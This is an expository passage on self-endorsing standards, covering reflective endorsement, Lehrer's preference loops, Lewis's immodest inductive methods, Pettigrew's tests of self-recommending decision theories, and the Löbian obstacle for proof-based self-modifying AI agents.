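The lawyer can also ask why usefulness should move her. Her concern for usefulness is just another inclination, and she can question it as she questioned her disapproval. Korsgaard concludes that people have to test each motive as it arises by asking, following Immanuel Kant, whether they could will the principle of acting on it as a law. Hume used reflective endorsement to justify morality as a whole, whereas Korsgaard thinks morality consists of testing one's motives in this way.

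### Lehrer's loop

The American philosopher Keith Lehrer described a similar loop involving preferences. In his terms, a *preference* results from evaluating one's desires, and *acceptance* results from evaluating one's beliefs. Someone who sees a stick in water may be strongly inclined to believe it is bent without accepting that it is.

In *Freedom, Preference and Autonomy*, Lehrer (1997) distinguishes several kinds of freedom that theories of endorsement tend to conflate. A woman may prefer to go running at every level: she prefers to run, prefers to have that preference, and so on. She may also be free in the sense that she could have preferred otherwise. But her preference is *autonomous*, in Lehrer's sense, when she has her whole structure of preferences about running because she prefers to have that structure. This preference is itself part of the structure, so it supports itself along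 with the rest.

This can be written as a fixed-point condition. Let S be a set of preferences, and let E(S) be S plus a preference for having all of S. The woman's preferences form a loop if E(S) = S, which means that S already contains the preference for having all of S. That preference has to pick out the set by a description, such as "all my preferences about running, including this one". This self-reference is not paradoxical, just as the sentence "This sentence contains five words" describes itself and is true.

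An infinite tower of endorsements does not meet this condition, even if they all agree. Let S₀ contain only the preference for running, let S₁ = E(S₀), let S₂ = E(S₁), and so on. Each set has one more preference than the last, so none of them is a fixed point. Let T be the infinite set of all preferences from every stage. Each preference in T is about some finite stage, and none is about T as a whole, so E(T) still contains a preference that T does not. The woman approves at every level, but unlike in a loop, she has never said whether she wants to be someone with this whole tower of preferences.

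Lehrer also requires that she have the structure *because* she prefers it. This seems to help with the scientist who implants a person's highest desire, since an implanted loop exists because of the scientist. Lehrer's later work complicates this. *Ultimate Freedom* describes a "power preference" that loops back onto itself and calls it a "fixed-point vector". *Ultimate Preference and Explanation* (Lehrer 2020) defines such a preference as one that explains a choice without appeal to anything further, including whatever explains the preference.

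That definition relies on the claim that when one thing explains a second and the second explains a third, the first doesn't always explain the third. A chance meeting at a party may explain why a couple had a daughter, and the daughter's skill may explain why she won a chess match, but the meeting doesn't explain the win. Similarly, a scientist might explain why the woman has her loop without explaining why she runs. This is less convincing if the scientist designed the loop to make her run, because then the scientist's plan seems to explain the running.

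Lehrer's *Self-Trust* (1997) describes the matching loop for belief. A person who accepts many things also accepts that she is trustworthy in what she accepts. If that principle is true, it also applies to her acceptance of the principle itself. Lehrer compares such a loop to a keystone, which holds an arch together while the rest of the arch supports it. Her record of being right about train times and faces supports her trust in herself, and that trust is part of what makes it reasonable to rely on the record.

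Pascal Engel (2012), in *Trust and the doxastic family*, examines this "loop of reason" and the notion of acceptance behind it. He doubts that a person's belief in her own reliability could make itself the keystone. Lehrer answers that the principle is necessary for knowledge but never sufficient. A driver who trusts herself to read a fuel gauge still needs independent evidence that the gauge works. The principle also has to be true, and a thoroughly deceived person could accept it on what look like the same grounds.

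### Asking a man whether he is honest

Thomas Reid, a contemporary critic of Hume, wrote in 1785 that if we doubted a man's honesty, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him. He thought it equally absurd to use reasoning to prove that reasoning is reliable. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* notes that Reid attacked Hume's argument about reason but agreed with him that reason cannot be defended by reason. Reid held that we must take the reliability of our faculties as a first principle. Lehrer, who admires Reid, adds that this principle also supports itself, but a false principle could do the same, just as a dishonest man could say he was honest.

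A *counter-inductive* rule, which reverses ordinary induction by predicting that the future will not resemble the past, makes the problem worse. A gambler who follows this rule has lost nearly every bet. He says he keeps using it because it has always failed before, so it should work next time. His answer is correct by the rule's own standard. If the rule began to succeed, he would have to expect it to fail, so it approves of itself only while it is doing badly. Induction approves of itself while it is doing well, which seems much better, but the gambler takes a record of success as a reason to expect failure.

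In ethics, the best-known example is G. A. Cohen's Mafioso. In her later lectures, Korsgaard grounds obligations in people's *practical identities*, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a parent or a citizen. In his commentary, published with the lectures in 1996, Cohen describes a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor. When the code requires him to do something hideous, he asks himself whether he really must do it, decides that he could not live with himself otherwise, and so seems to pass the test of reflection.

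Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's sense of obligation is real but that he has stopped reflecting too soon. If he kept asking why his identity matters, he would find that he values it because he is a human being who needs reasons to live and act. He would then have to value humanity in other people, and so give up the code. This is her main disagreement with Cohen. Her argument depends heavily on the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing other people's, because the Mafioso could agree that his own matters to him and still ask why a stranger's should. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks how the reflective self determines what its reasons are. If it uses standards the Mafioso already has, more reflection may only bring him back to the code.

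Hutcheson's reply to his opponents helps somewhat here. We have to judge our standards by some standard, so if circularity were a fatal objection, it would count against every way of judging. Circularity is therefore not a special problem for self-approval, but this gives us no reason to prefer our own self-approving standards to the gambler's.

A better reply is that the test can disqualify a faculty even though it cannot certify one. In Reid's own example, a man who says "I never lie" tells us little, since honest men and liars could both say it. But if he says "I sometimes lie", then he does, because a man who never lied would not say so. Similarly, if careful reasoning leads to the conclusion that reasoning sometimes goes wrong, then either the conclusion is correct or the reasoning that led to it went wrong, and in both cases reasoning sometimes goes wrong.

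Hume considered the objection that a skeptic has no right to use reason against reason. He answered that the skeptic provisionally accepts reason's authority at the start, and that the argument then weakens both reason and itself. The skeptic does not need the argument to keep its full force, because the problem is that reason produced it at all. But a negative result of this kind shows only that reason is not completely reliable. Someone who finds that they reason badly late at night has grounds for checking the work they did then, but not for giving up reasoning.

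The gambler's rule and the Mafioso's code both pass when each is judged only by itself, but the broader test gives them more ways to fail. The gambler may want to keep his house, and the Mafioso may notice that men who live by the code seldom see their grandchildren grow up. Whether these considerations count against the rule or the code depends on how much each man cares about them.

Disqualifying a decision rule is also less straightforward than disqualifying a way of forming beliefs. When a person's reasoning undermines itself, the objection is that it leads to false conclusions, but an agent may reject its own decision rule just to collect a reward like the one in the Alphabetical Box.

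## Whether decision theories recommend themselves

Rewards like the one in the Alphabetical Box complicate the question of self-approval because they depend on how an agent decides as well as on what it chooses. In 1971, the philosopher David Lewis devised a cleaner test for ways of forming beliefs, based only on their results. Richard Pettigrew later applied the same idea to decision theories by working out which theory an agent would choose if it used its current theory to decide.

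### Immodest methods

An inductive method is a systematic way of turning evidence into credences, or degrees of belief. *Immodest Inductive Methods* (Lewis 1971) calls a method *immodest* if it rates itself at least as accurate as any of its rivals. Immodesty is little reason to trust a method, since crystal-gazing could also predict that crystal-gazing is accurate. But Lewis thought that a lack of immodesty was a good reason for distrust. Someone who trusts a method and wants to be accurate should switch to a rival if the method rates that rival as more accurate. Lewis compared such a method to a consumer magazine that rates another magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable.

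Whether a credence approves of itself depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7. We count the truth as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and measure error by the squared distance from the truth. A credence of q then has an error of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects it to have an error of

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

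Her expected squared error is lowest, at 0.21, when q is 0.7, so her credence approves of itself. If we measure error by plain distance instead, the expected error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is 0.42 at her own credence but only 0.30 at q = 1. By this measure she should expect to do better by being certain of rain, even though she thinks there is a 30 percent chance it will stay dry.

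A *scoring rule* is a measure of this kind. It is *strictly proper* if, as *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) puts it, "every credence expects itself to be the best." Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give an equivalent definition for forecasts, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she really believes. Squared error is strictly proper, so every credence is a fixed point under it. Absolute error is not strictly proper because, as *Proper Scoring Rules* notes, it moves every credence above ½ to 1 and every credence below ½ to 0. Its only fixed points are 0, ½ and 1, and ½ is one only because every credence has the same expected error for someone with credence ½.

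Lewis applied his test to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose a person draws ten balls from an urn of red and blue balls and seven are red. Carnap's methods add λ imaginary balls to the sample, half of each color, and use the share of red balls in the enlarged sample as the credence that the next ball is red. With λ = 0 this is 7/10, and with λ = 10 it is 12/20, so a higher λ means learning more cautiously from the sample. Lewis proved that exactly one of these methods is immodest for any given sample when accuracy is measured by mean squared error. But when the sample is empty or all of one color, that method is λ = 0. Someone who used it after drawing a single red ball would be certain that the next ball was red. Lewis attributed this problem to the measure of accuracy and kept the requirement of immodesty.

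Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up the equations. In reply, Lewis explained in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) that Spielman's remedy was to estimate a method's accuracy without considering how it would do in circumstances the evidence has ruled out. With that correction, all of Carnap's methods, rather than just one, are immodest (self-approving) on any evidence. Spielman concluded that Lewis's criterion was of no value for choosing a method.

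One way to choose a measure is to ask what a credence is worth to someone who acts on it. Suppose someone will offer the forecaster a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price between 0 and 1, and she thinks every price equally likely. If she acts on a credence of q, she buys the ticket whenever the price is below q. Averaged over all prices, she gains q − q²/2 if it rains and loses q²/2 if it doesn't. Since her actual credence is 0.7, she expects to gain 0.7q − q²/2. This is highest at q = 0.7, where she expects to gain 0.245, compared with 0.2 at q = 1. Acting on any other q lowers her expected gain by half of (q − 0.7)², which gives her a practical reason to care about squared error.

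Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, credits Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein with the idea of scoring credences by the decisions they lead to under a fixed decision theory. Pettigrew adapts this idea to compare decision theories while keeping the credences fixed.

### The choice between theories

Pettigrew's example of an ordinary decision is a choice between two medicines for a patient who has one of two illnesses, with credence 0.4 in the first illness and 0.6 in the second. On a scale from 0 to 1 (Pettigrew's figures divided by ten), the first medicine is worth 0.9 if the patient has the first illness and 0.3 if the patient has the second. The second medicine is worth 0 if the patient has the first illness and 1 if the patient has the second. The first medicine has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 and the second has 0.6, so expected utility theory permits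 only the second.

We can write any decision with two states and two options as four numbers, (a, b; c, d), where a and b are the first option's utilities in the two states and c and d are the second option's. The medicine decision is (0.9, 0.3; 0, 1).

Suppose an agent knows she will face some decision of this form but doesn't know which. She has a probability distribution over the possibilities and must choose a decision theory before she finds out. In this *meta-decision*, the options are decision theories. Each state of the meta-decision specifies the decision she will face, which of that decision's two states is the true one, and which option she will pick if her theory permits both. A theory's utility in a state is the utility of the option it would lead her to pick. If she faces the medicine decision and has the first illness, expected utility theory has utility 0, because it leads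 her to take the wrong medicine. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, has utility 0.9.

A theory is self-recommending if it passes the weak test in this meta-decision, and Pettigrew calls it *self-undermining* if it fails.

Expected utility theory passes, and the proof is short. Let μ(D) be the probability of facing decision D, let p(s) be the agent's credence in state s, and let u(T(D), s) be the utility in that state of the option that theory T picks. The expected utility of using T is

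V(T) = Σ_D μ(D) × [Σ_s p(s) × u(T(D), s)].

The part in brackets is the expected utility of T's pick in decision D. Expected utility theory always picks an option with the highest possible value, so no other theory can do better in any single decision. Its average over all decisions, V, is therefore at least as high as any rival's. For example, suppose the agent has an even chance of facing the medicine decision or one in which every option is worth 0.5. Expected utility theory is then worth 0.55 and maximin 0.52.

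The proof assumes that the states do not depend on what the agent chooses, as in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory. It therefore does not cover causal decision theory in cases like Newcomb's problem, where a predictor responds to the way the agent decides.

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, strengthen the result in two ways. They allow the true state to depend on which decision the agent faces, as long as she updates her credences when she learns which one it is. They also prove that any strategy with a positive probability of picking an option that doesn't maximize expected utility is worse than one that always maximizes it. Expected utility theory is therefore strictly self-approving, meaning that an agent who uses it permits only strategies that choose as she would, except perhaps in decisions she is certain she won't face.

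### Agents who dislike risk

Many people are more cautious than expected utility theory allows. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends *risk-weighted expected utility theory*, which permits this caution. For a gamble with two outcomes, expected utility is the utility of the worse outcome plus p times the extra utility of the better one, where p is the better outcome's probability. Buchak's theory replaces p with r(p), where r is a *risk function* that represents the agent's attitude to risk. Expected utility theory values an even chance of 3 units of utility or nothing at 1.5. If r(p) = p², Buchak's theory values it at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the agent would rather have 1 unit for certain. Exponents above 1 make an agent cautious, exponents below 1 make her seek risk, and an exponent of 1 gives expected utility theory.

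Pettigrew calculated what such agents would choose in the meta-decision if they had a credence of 0.3 in the first state and a uniform distribution over decisions.

| Agent's own exponent | Exponents she prefers to her own | Does she prefer expected utility theory? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1.1 | Yes |
| 0.7 | between 0.7 and 1.03 | Yes |
| 1 | none | It is her own theory |
| 1.5 | between 1.05 and 1.5 | No |
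| 2 | between 1.2 and 2 | No |

The cautious agents would prefer to be less cautious, but still somewhat cautious. This pattern depends on which decisions they expect to face. When Pettigrew had agents choose whether to buy a bet at an unknown price, the agent with exponent 2 wanted to be slightly more cautious, preferring an exponent of 2.1 under several distributions over the price.

Pettigrew and colleagues tried nine credences, 15 exponents and 25 distributions over decisions with two states and two options. In all 3,375 combinations, the agent preferred some strategy that her own theory would not have led her to follow. But Pettigrew did not prove that every exponent other than 1 fails.

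They also explain why such conflicts arise, using a pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose an investor has an 11 percent chance of being offered a choice between two stocks to buy. If she doesn't get the offer, she receives £1 million. The safe stock pays £1 million. The risky one pays nothing if a certain company goes bust, which has a probability of 1/11, and £5 million otherwise. She has to leave instructions for her broker.

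Suppose her utilities for nothing, £1 million and £5 million are 0, 1 and 1.5, and her risk function is p². If she were choosing between the stocks herself, the risky one would be worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, and the safe one 1, so she would prefer the risky one. But if she tells her broker to buy the risky stock, she has a 1 percent chance of ending up with nothing, an 89 percent chance of £1 million and a 10 percent chance of £5 million. This gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 0.5, or about 0.985. Telling the broker to buy the safe stock guarantees her £1 million and is worth 1. She therefore wants her broker to refuse a stock that she would buy herself.

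Another investor with Allais's preferences might choose the safe stock when the offer comes. Her conflict appears if she gets nothing, instead of £1 million, when no offer comes. Her instructions to the broker then give her either an 11 percent chance of £1 million or a 10 percent chance of £5 million. Allais noted that many people prefer the second gamble, and if she does, she will want her broker to buy the risky stock.

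Allais's preferences violate Independence, the principle that if you prefer one option to another, you should also prefer a lottery that might yield the first to an otherwise identical lottery that might yield the second. Pettigrew and colleagues show that, given modest further assumptions, any violation of Independence leads to a case in which an agent rejects her own theory.

Failing this test is different from being open to exploitation, a more familiar objection to such theories. *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025) describes a very cautious agent, with the risk function p³, who thinks a tennis player has an even chance of winning. A bookie offers her a £1 bet that pays £3 if the player wins, then another £1 bet that pays £3 if the player loses. Buying both would guarantee her a £1 profit, but she declines each. Suppose she had thought beforehand that each bet was equally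 likely to be on the player winning or losing, independently of the other. Buying both would then risk a £2 loss, and by her own theory that plan is worth about −0.69, compared with about −0.63 for buying only one and 0 for declining both. She therefore approves of declining both, even though doing so sometimes costs her a guaranteed profit.

### Imprecise credences and total ignorance

Some philosophers think evidence is often too limited to support an exact credence. They would describe a person's confidence in rain as a range, such as 0.3 to 0.6. Pettigrew tested six rules for making decisions with such a range.

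| Rule | Options it permits |
|---|---|
| Midpoint | Those with the highest expected utility at the middle of the range |
| Global Dominance | All except those whose highest expected utility is below another option's lowest |
| Γ-Maximin | Those whose lowest expected utility is as high as possible |
| Γ-Maxi | All except those that another option beats on lowest or highest expected utility while at least matching them on the other |
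| E-Admissibility | Those that are best according to at least one credence in the range |
| Maximality | All except those that a single alternative beats according to every credence in the range |

Only the midpoint rule always passed. The other five each failed for at least some ranges. For example, an agent with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 who uses Γ-Maximin would rather use the midpoint rule. Few defenders of imprecise credences like the midpoint rule, because a person who follows it behaves exactly as if they had a precise credence.

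The 2025 paper by Pettigrew and colleagues confirms the verdict on Γ-Maximin but softens it for E-Admissibility and Maximality. An example based on work by Daniel Ellsberg shows why. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent will draw one ball and has an even chance of facing either of two choices. In the first, she can take a bet that pays £10 if the ball is red, or one that pays £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise. In the second, she can take a bet that pays £10 if the ball is black or yellow, or one that pays £1 if it is black and £11 otherwise.

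Under Γ-Maximin she takes the £10 bet in both choices, because its expected value doesn't depend on the unknown proportions. Whichever color she draws, this strategy pays £10 in one choice and nothing in the other, an average of £5. The opposite strategy pays £11 in one and £1 in the other, an average of £6. When she uses Γ-Maximin to choose a strategy, she therefore rejects the only one that follows Γ-Maximin in each choice.

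E-Admissibility permits either bet in each choice. The £10 bet is best in the first choice only if the probability of black is at most 7/30, and best in the second only if it is at least 13/30. No single probability meets both conditions, so an agent using E-Admissibility rejects the strategy of taking both £10 bets, even though she permits each one on its own. She still permits other strategies that follow her rule, such as the one that is best if the probability of black is 1/5.

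In *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew introduced terms for this difference. A theory is *strongly self-recommending* if it permits every strategy that follows it, *weakly self-undermining* if it rejects some of them, and *strongly self-undermining* if it rejects them all. If your theory is strongly self-recommending, you would be happy to let anyone else who uses it choose for you. The lecture listed Γ-Maximin only as weakly self-undermining, but the urn example shows that it can also be strongly self-undermining.

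Let C(T) be the set of strategies that follow theory T, and let R(T) be the set that T permits in the meta-decision. Strong self-recommendation means that everything in C(T) is also in R(T). Strict self-approval, applied to the property of following T, means that everything in R(T) is also in C(T). If we ignore decisions with zero probability, expected utility theory passes both tests. E-Admissibility can fail the first and pass the second. It passes the second if the agent treats the true state as completely independent of which decision she will face, because she then permits only strategies that maximize expected utility for a single credence in her range, and all of those strategies follow E-Admissibility.

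In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew judged E-Admissibility more harshly because he assumed that, when the rule permits several options, a tie-breaker unrelated to the decision settles which one the agent picks. The 2025 paper finds that choosing at random among permitted options often fails too. An agent can pass by picking one credence from her range and acting on it in every decision. Pettigrew and colleagues call this coordination, and grant that one might doubt its value when the agent will face only one of the decisions. It is also unclear how far an agent who coordinates differs from one with a precise credence.

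Maximality is more lenient, because it rejects a strategy only if a single alternative is better under every credence in the range. In the urn example, it rejects taking both £10 bets if the two choices are equally likely. If the first choice has a probability of only 0.1, maximality rejects no strategy.

Pettigrew also considered agents who have no credences. Maximin passes the test for these agents because every theory has the same worst case. The agent might face a decision in which both options are worth 0, and then no theory could get her more. Maximin therefore permits every theory, including itself. A stricter version of maximin also passes. It adds a ban on *weakly dominated* options, which are those for which some other option is never worse and sometimes better. So an agent can pass the test without maximizing expected utility.

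Pettigrew uses the test only to rule theories out, since a theory that permits every option passes trivially. Global Dominance forbids very little, but it still fails when the agent's credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, because the midpoint rule is clearly better by Global Dominance's own standard.

### Does self-rejection refute a theory?

Pettigrew and colleagues argue that a self-undermining theory cannot be correct. The argument runs as follows:

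1. Suppose theory T is correct, so that it forbids exactly those options that are irrational.
2. T forbids choosing in accordance with T.
3. It is therefore irrational to choose in accordance with T.
4. It can never be irrational to choose in accordance with the correct theory.
5. T is therefore not correct.

The fourth premise is the questionable one. The test assumes that using a theory takes no time or effort and that the agent never misapplies it. Difficulty is therefore not a reason to reject the premise, even though a correct theory could be too difficult for people to use and they might do better with a simple rule of thumb. A theory that fails the test must fail for some other reason.

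In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) discusses the self-interest theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. This theory can imply that people should stop following it. In one example, a robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber's threats stop working. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally. Parfit concludes that a theory does not fail in its own terms when it implies that we should become disposed to act against it. It could still be true even if it implied that we should believe a different theory.

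Parfit (2001) used the same distinction against David Gauthier, who thought that if being trustworthy is in our interests, it must be rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for us. Parfit replied that a disposition that leads us to act irrationally can still be in our interests. If so, the fourth premise is false as it stands. In the lecture, Pettigrew raised the related worry that every theory may undermine itself when the way we choose affects the state of the world.

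Pettigrew and colleagues can respond by narrowing the premise to cases like the meta-decision, where a theory affects the outcome only through the options it leads the agent to pick. The premise would then be that, in such cases, it can't be irrational to choose in accordance with the correct theory. Parfit's examples do not contradict this narrower premise, since the agent's state of mind affects the outcome in another way. The robber gives up because of the man's state of mind, and other people make agreements with Gauthier's promise-keeper because they can see that he is trustworthy.

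But a defender of risk-weighted theory can still use Parfit's distinction between the best act and the best disposition to have. When the investor leaves her instructions, she has an 89 percent chance of getting £1 million without any offer, and buying the safe stock if an offer comes would make the million certain. Once the offer arrives, that chance is gone. She may think that it was rational to tell her broker to buy the safe stock and that it is now rational to buy the risky one. An agent who maximizes expected utility would never disagree with her earlier self in this way, because the chance of getting the million without an offer would have added the same amount to the value of either instruction. Defenders and critics of Independence disagree about whether that chance should matter to the investor.

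Pettigrew hoped that the test would avoid such stalemates by judging each theory by its own standard. The second premise does judge the investor's theory this way, since that theory tells her to instruct the broker differently. But the fourth premise is not part of her theory, and she can reject it. The argument therefore does not refute her theory, though it identifies a real drawback. She would pay to stop herself from buying the risky stock, although she expects no temptation, no change in her desires and no mistake in her reasoning.

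Pettigrew and colleagues consider three other replies. A defender could say that the theory applies to ordinary choices but not to choices between strategies. But the investor's choice of instructions has the same probabilities and payoffs as an ordinary gamble, so the defender would have to explain why the theory covers one and not the other. A second reply is that the investor's credences should change when she learns which offer she has received, even if the offer carries no information about the company. This could remove the conflict, but the defender would have to abandon the standard way of learning from evidence. Finally, a defender might say that the investor's situation is contrived and unlikely to arise. That is a reasonable point about the Allais example, but judging by the 3,375 combinations, the conflict does not seem confined to such cases.

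Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* replies to earlier criticisms by Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, not to the self-recommendation test. One of Pettigrew's arguments concerned accuracy. Suppose a fair coin decides two bets, one paying 100 on heads and the other 100 on tails. An agent with the risk function p² values each bet at 25, while an expected utility maximizer values each at 50. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other nothing, so the cautious agent's squared errors total 6,250, compared with 5,000 for the maximizer. Buchak points out that worse estimates in this sense don't mean the agent chooses worse acts. She also notes that the result depends on penalizing large errors disproportionately. If we measured error by plain distance, both totals would be 100.

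Buchak also holds that cautious agents can be rational over time if they plan in either of two ways. Pettigrew's investor could try both. A *resolute* agent chooses the best strategy in advance and sticks to it, so the investor would buy the safe stock when the offer came. But that choice would violate her theory as applied to the offer alone. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will do later and plans around it. If the investor has no broker and no way to bind herself, she knows that she will buy the risky stock whatever she decides now, so she cannot plan on buying the safe one and has no better strategy to choose. Briggs denies that sophisticated choice makes cautious agents rational over time. Even if it does, the investor approves of her strategy only because she has no alternative, and she would reject it again as soon as she found a broker.

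## Self-trust in agents that act only on proofs

Pettigrew's meta-decision assumes that an agent can work out what each candidate theory would choose in every decision the agent might face. An agent that builds a successor cleverer than itself can't do this. If a programmer's chess program beats her, she could not have listed its moves beforehand, or she could have played them herself, but she could have known how the program selects them.

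In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only when they can prove the action will serve their goal. They called their agents "tiling" agents. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, such agents approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats. The tiling problem is whether an agent that acts only on proofs can prove that it should build a successor that works the same way.

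Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required a solution to respect the *Vingean principle*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It holds that an agent must approve its successor based on the successor's general design, because it can't foresee the successor's particular choices. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent may therefore assume that its successor will act only on valid proofs, but not that it will turn left.

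The same report concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. It defends proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. (Demski and two coauthors have since studied agents that act on probabilities instead.)

### Proofs and theories

A *formal theory* consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further sentences from them. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A computer can check a proof without understanding it. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a theory about adding and multiplying whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is strong enough for nearly all of mathematics.

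A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. In ordinary logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an agent with an inconsistent theory could justify any action. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition. For example, a theory that proves some whole number has a certain property, when none does, is unsound. It may still be consistent, because checking numbers one at a time would never refute the claim.

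Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory containing arithmetic can describe its own proofs. If we give every sentence and proof a code number, "P is provable" becomes a statement about numbers. He also showed that no such theory can prove its own consistency if it is consistent and a computer could list its axioms.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved the more general result that if a theory proves the sentence "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), this means that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

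This is surprising because it seems that a theory should be able to prove "if P is provable, then P" for any sentence P, including ones that nobody has settled. Löb's argument uses a self-referential sentence L, "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose the theory proves "if P is provable, then P".
2. If L is provable, then the theory can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
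3. P follows from L together with "L is provable". So if L is provable, P is provable too, and the theory can prove this.
4. From steps 1 and 3, the theory proves "if L is provable, then P".
5. But that is exactly what L says, so the theory has proved L.
6. It can therefore prove "L is provable", and with step 4 this gives P.

When P is "0 = 1", the statement "if P is provable, then P" amounts to saying that the theory is consistent. Gödel showed that a theory that proved this would also prove that 0 = 1.

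Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the same problem affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Löb's argument needs a self-referential sentence like L and three assumptions about the agent: it believes whatever its logic proves, it believes Q if it believes both P and "if P, then Q", and whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. The standard logics make all three assumptions, and people can understand sentences like L. The usual logic of knowledge also assumes that whatever an agent knows is true. If we then allow sentences like L, the agent knows everything, including falsehoods.

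Ahrenbach's remedy is to remove one of the axioms. We could, for example, allow people to believe things without believing that they believe them. This doesn't help an agent that acts on proofs in arithmetic or set theory, because provability in those theories meets all of Löb's conditions automatically.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent wants a greenhouse to stay above freezing and is considering building a successor to look after it. Both agents use the same theory, T. The parent has read the successor's code and knows that its motors move only when it has a valid proof in T that the movement will serve the goal. The parent would like to reason as follows, where b is any action the successor might take:

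1. If the successor does b, then T proves "if the successor does b, the greenhouse stays above freezing".
2. If T proves that sentence, then the sentence is true.
3. So if the successor does b, the greenhouse stays above freezing.
4. This holds for every b, so the successor will keep the greenhouse above freezing.

The parent gets line 1 from the successor's code. Line 2 is the trust step. The parent needs it for every action open to the successor, including opening all the windows in January, because it can't foresee which action the successor will choose. By Löb's theorem, if T proves the trust step for opening the windows, then T also proves "if the successor opens the windows, the greenhouse stays above freezing". The successor could find that proof too, and would then be free to open the windows.

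This is the *Löbian obstacle*. If T proves the trust step for every action, it also licenses every action, so the successor's proof checker no longer rules anything out. If T doesn't prove the trust step, the parent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. A designer who believes that T is sound can use the four lines to justify building the parent, but the parent can't use them to justify building its successor.

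The problem arises even if the successor never acts. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine needs before it can act. The machine can conclude that the sentence is provable but not that it is true, so it has to check every line of the proof itself, although it already knows the check will succeed. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine may be unable to act even though it knows a proof exists.

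Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, treat leaving one's code alone as a special case of self-modification, where the agent replaces itself with an identical one. Their agents have a default action, such as doing nothing, and take another action only when a component called the suggester supplies a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The designers don't have to trust the suggester, because the agent checks each proof.

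Fallenstein and Soares also applied their analysis to the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such a machine runs into the obstacle because it can't prove that a copy of itself would be consistent. It also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine could "prove" that any plan is good and might, by luck, pick the best one, which no rewrite could improve on.

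### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest solution is for each agent to build a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent using T₇ can prove the trust step for a successor using T₆, which can do the same for a successor using T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

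Starting with a stronger theory only postpones this. Even an agent whose theory proves that every Tₙ is sound has to choose a particular Tₙ for its successor, and n falls with each successor after that. Later successors can also prove less mathematics. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, but it becomes provable if we add axioms saying that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

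Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided the countdown by having each theory assert the soundness of the one with the next *higher* number, so that T₀ asserts the soundness of T₁, T₁ that of T₂, and so on forever. The obvious version fails because all the theories follow the same pattern, which lets T₀ prove that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ if we raise every index by one. Since T₀ asserts the soundness of T₁, it would also prove its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

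They blocked this argument by having Tₙ vouch for Tₙ₊₁ only if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and a calculation can confirm this for any particular n. Each theory can therefore vouch for the next. But these theories extend Peano arithmetic and can't prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would prove ZFC consistent. T₀ therefore can't prove that raising the indices is always allowed.

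An agent can now approve an endless line of successors, but its theory proves that ZFC is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which would make ZFC inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians believe, these theories are also consistent, but they are unsound because this theorem is false.

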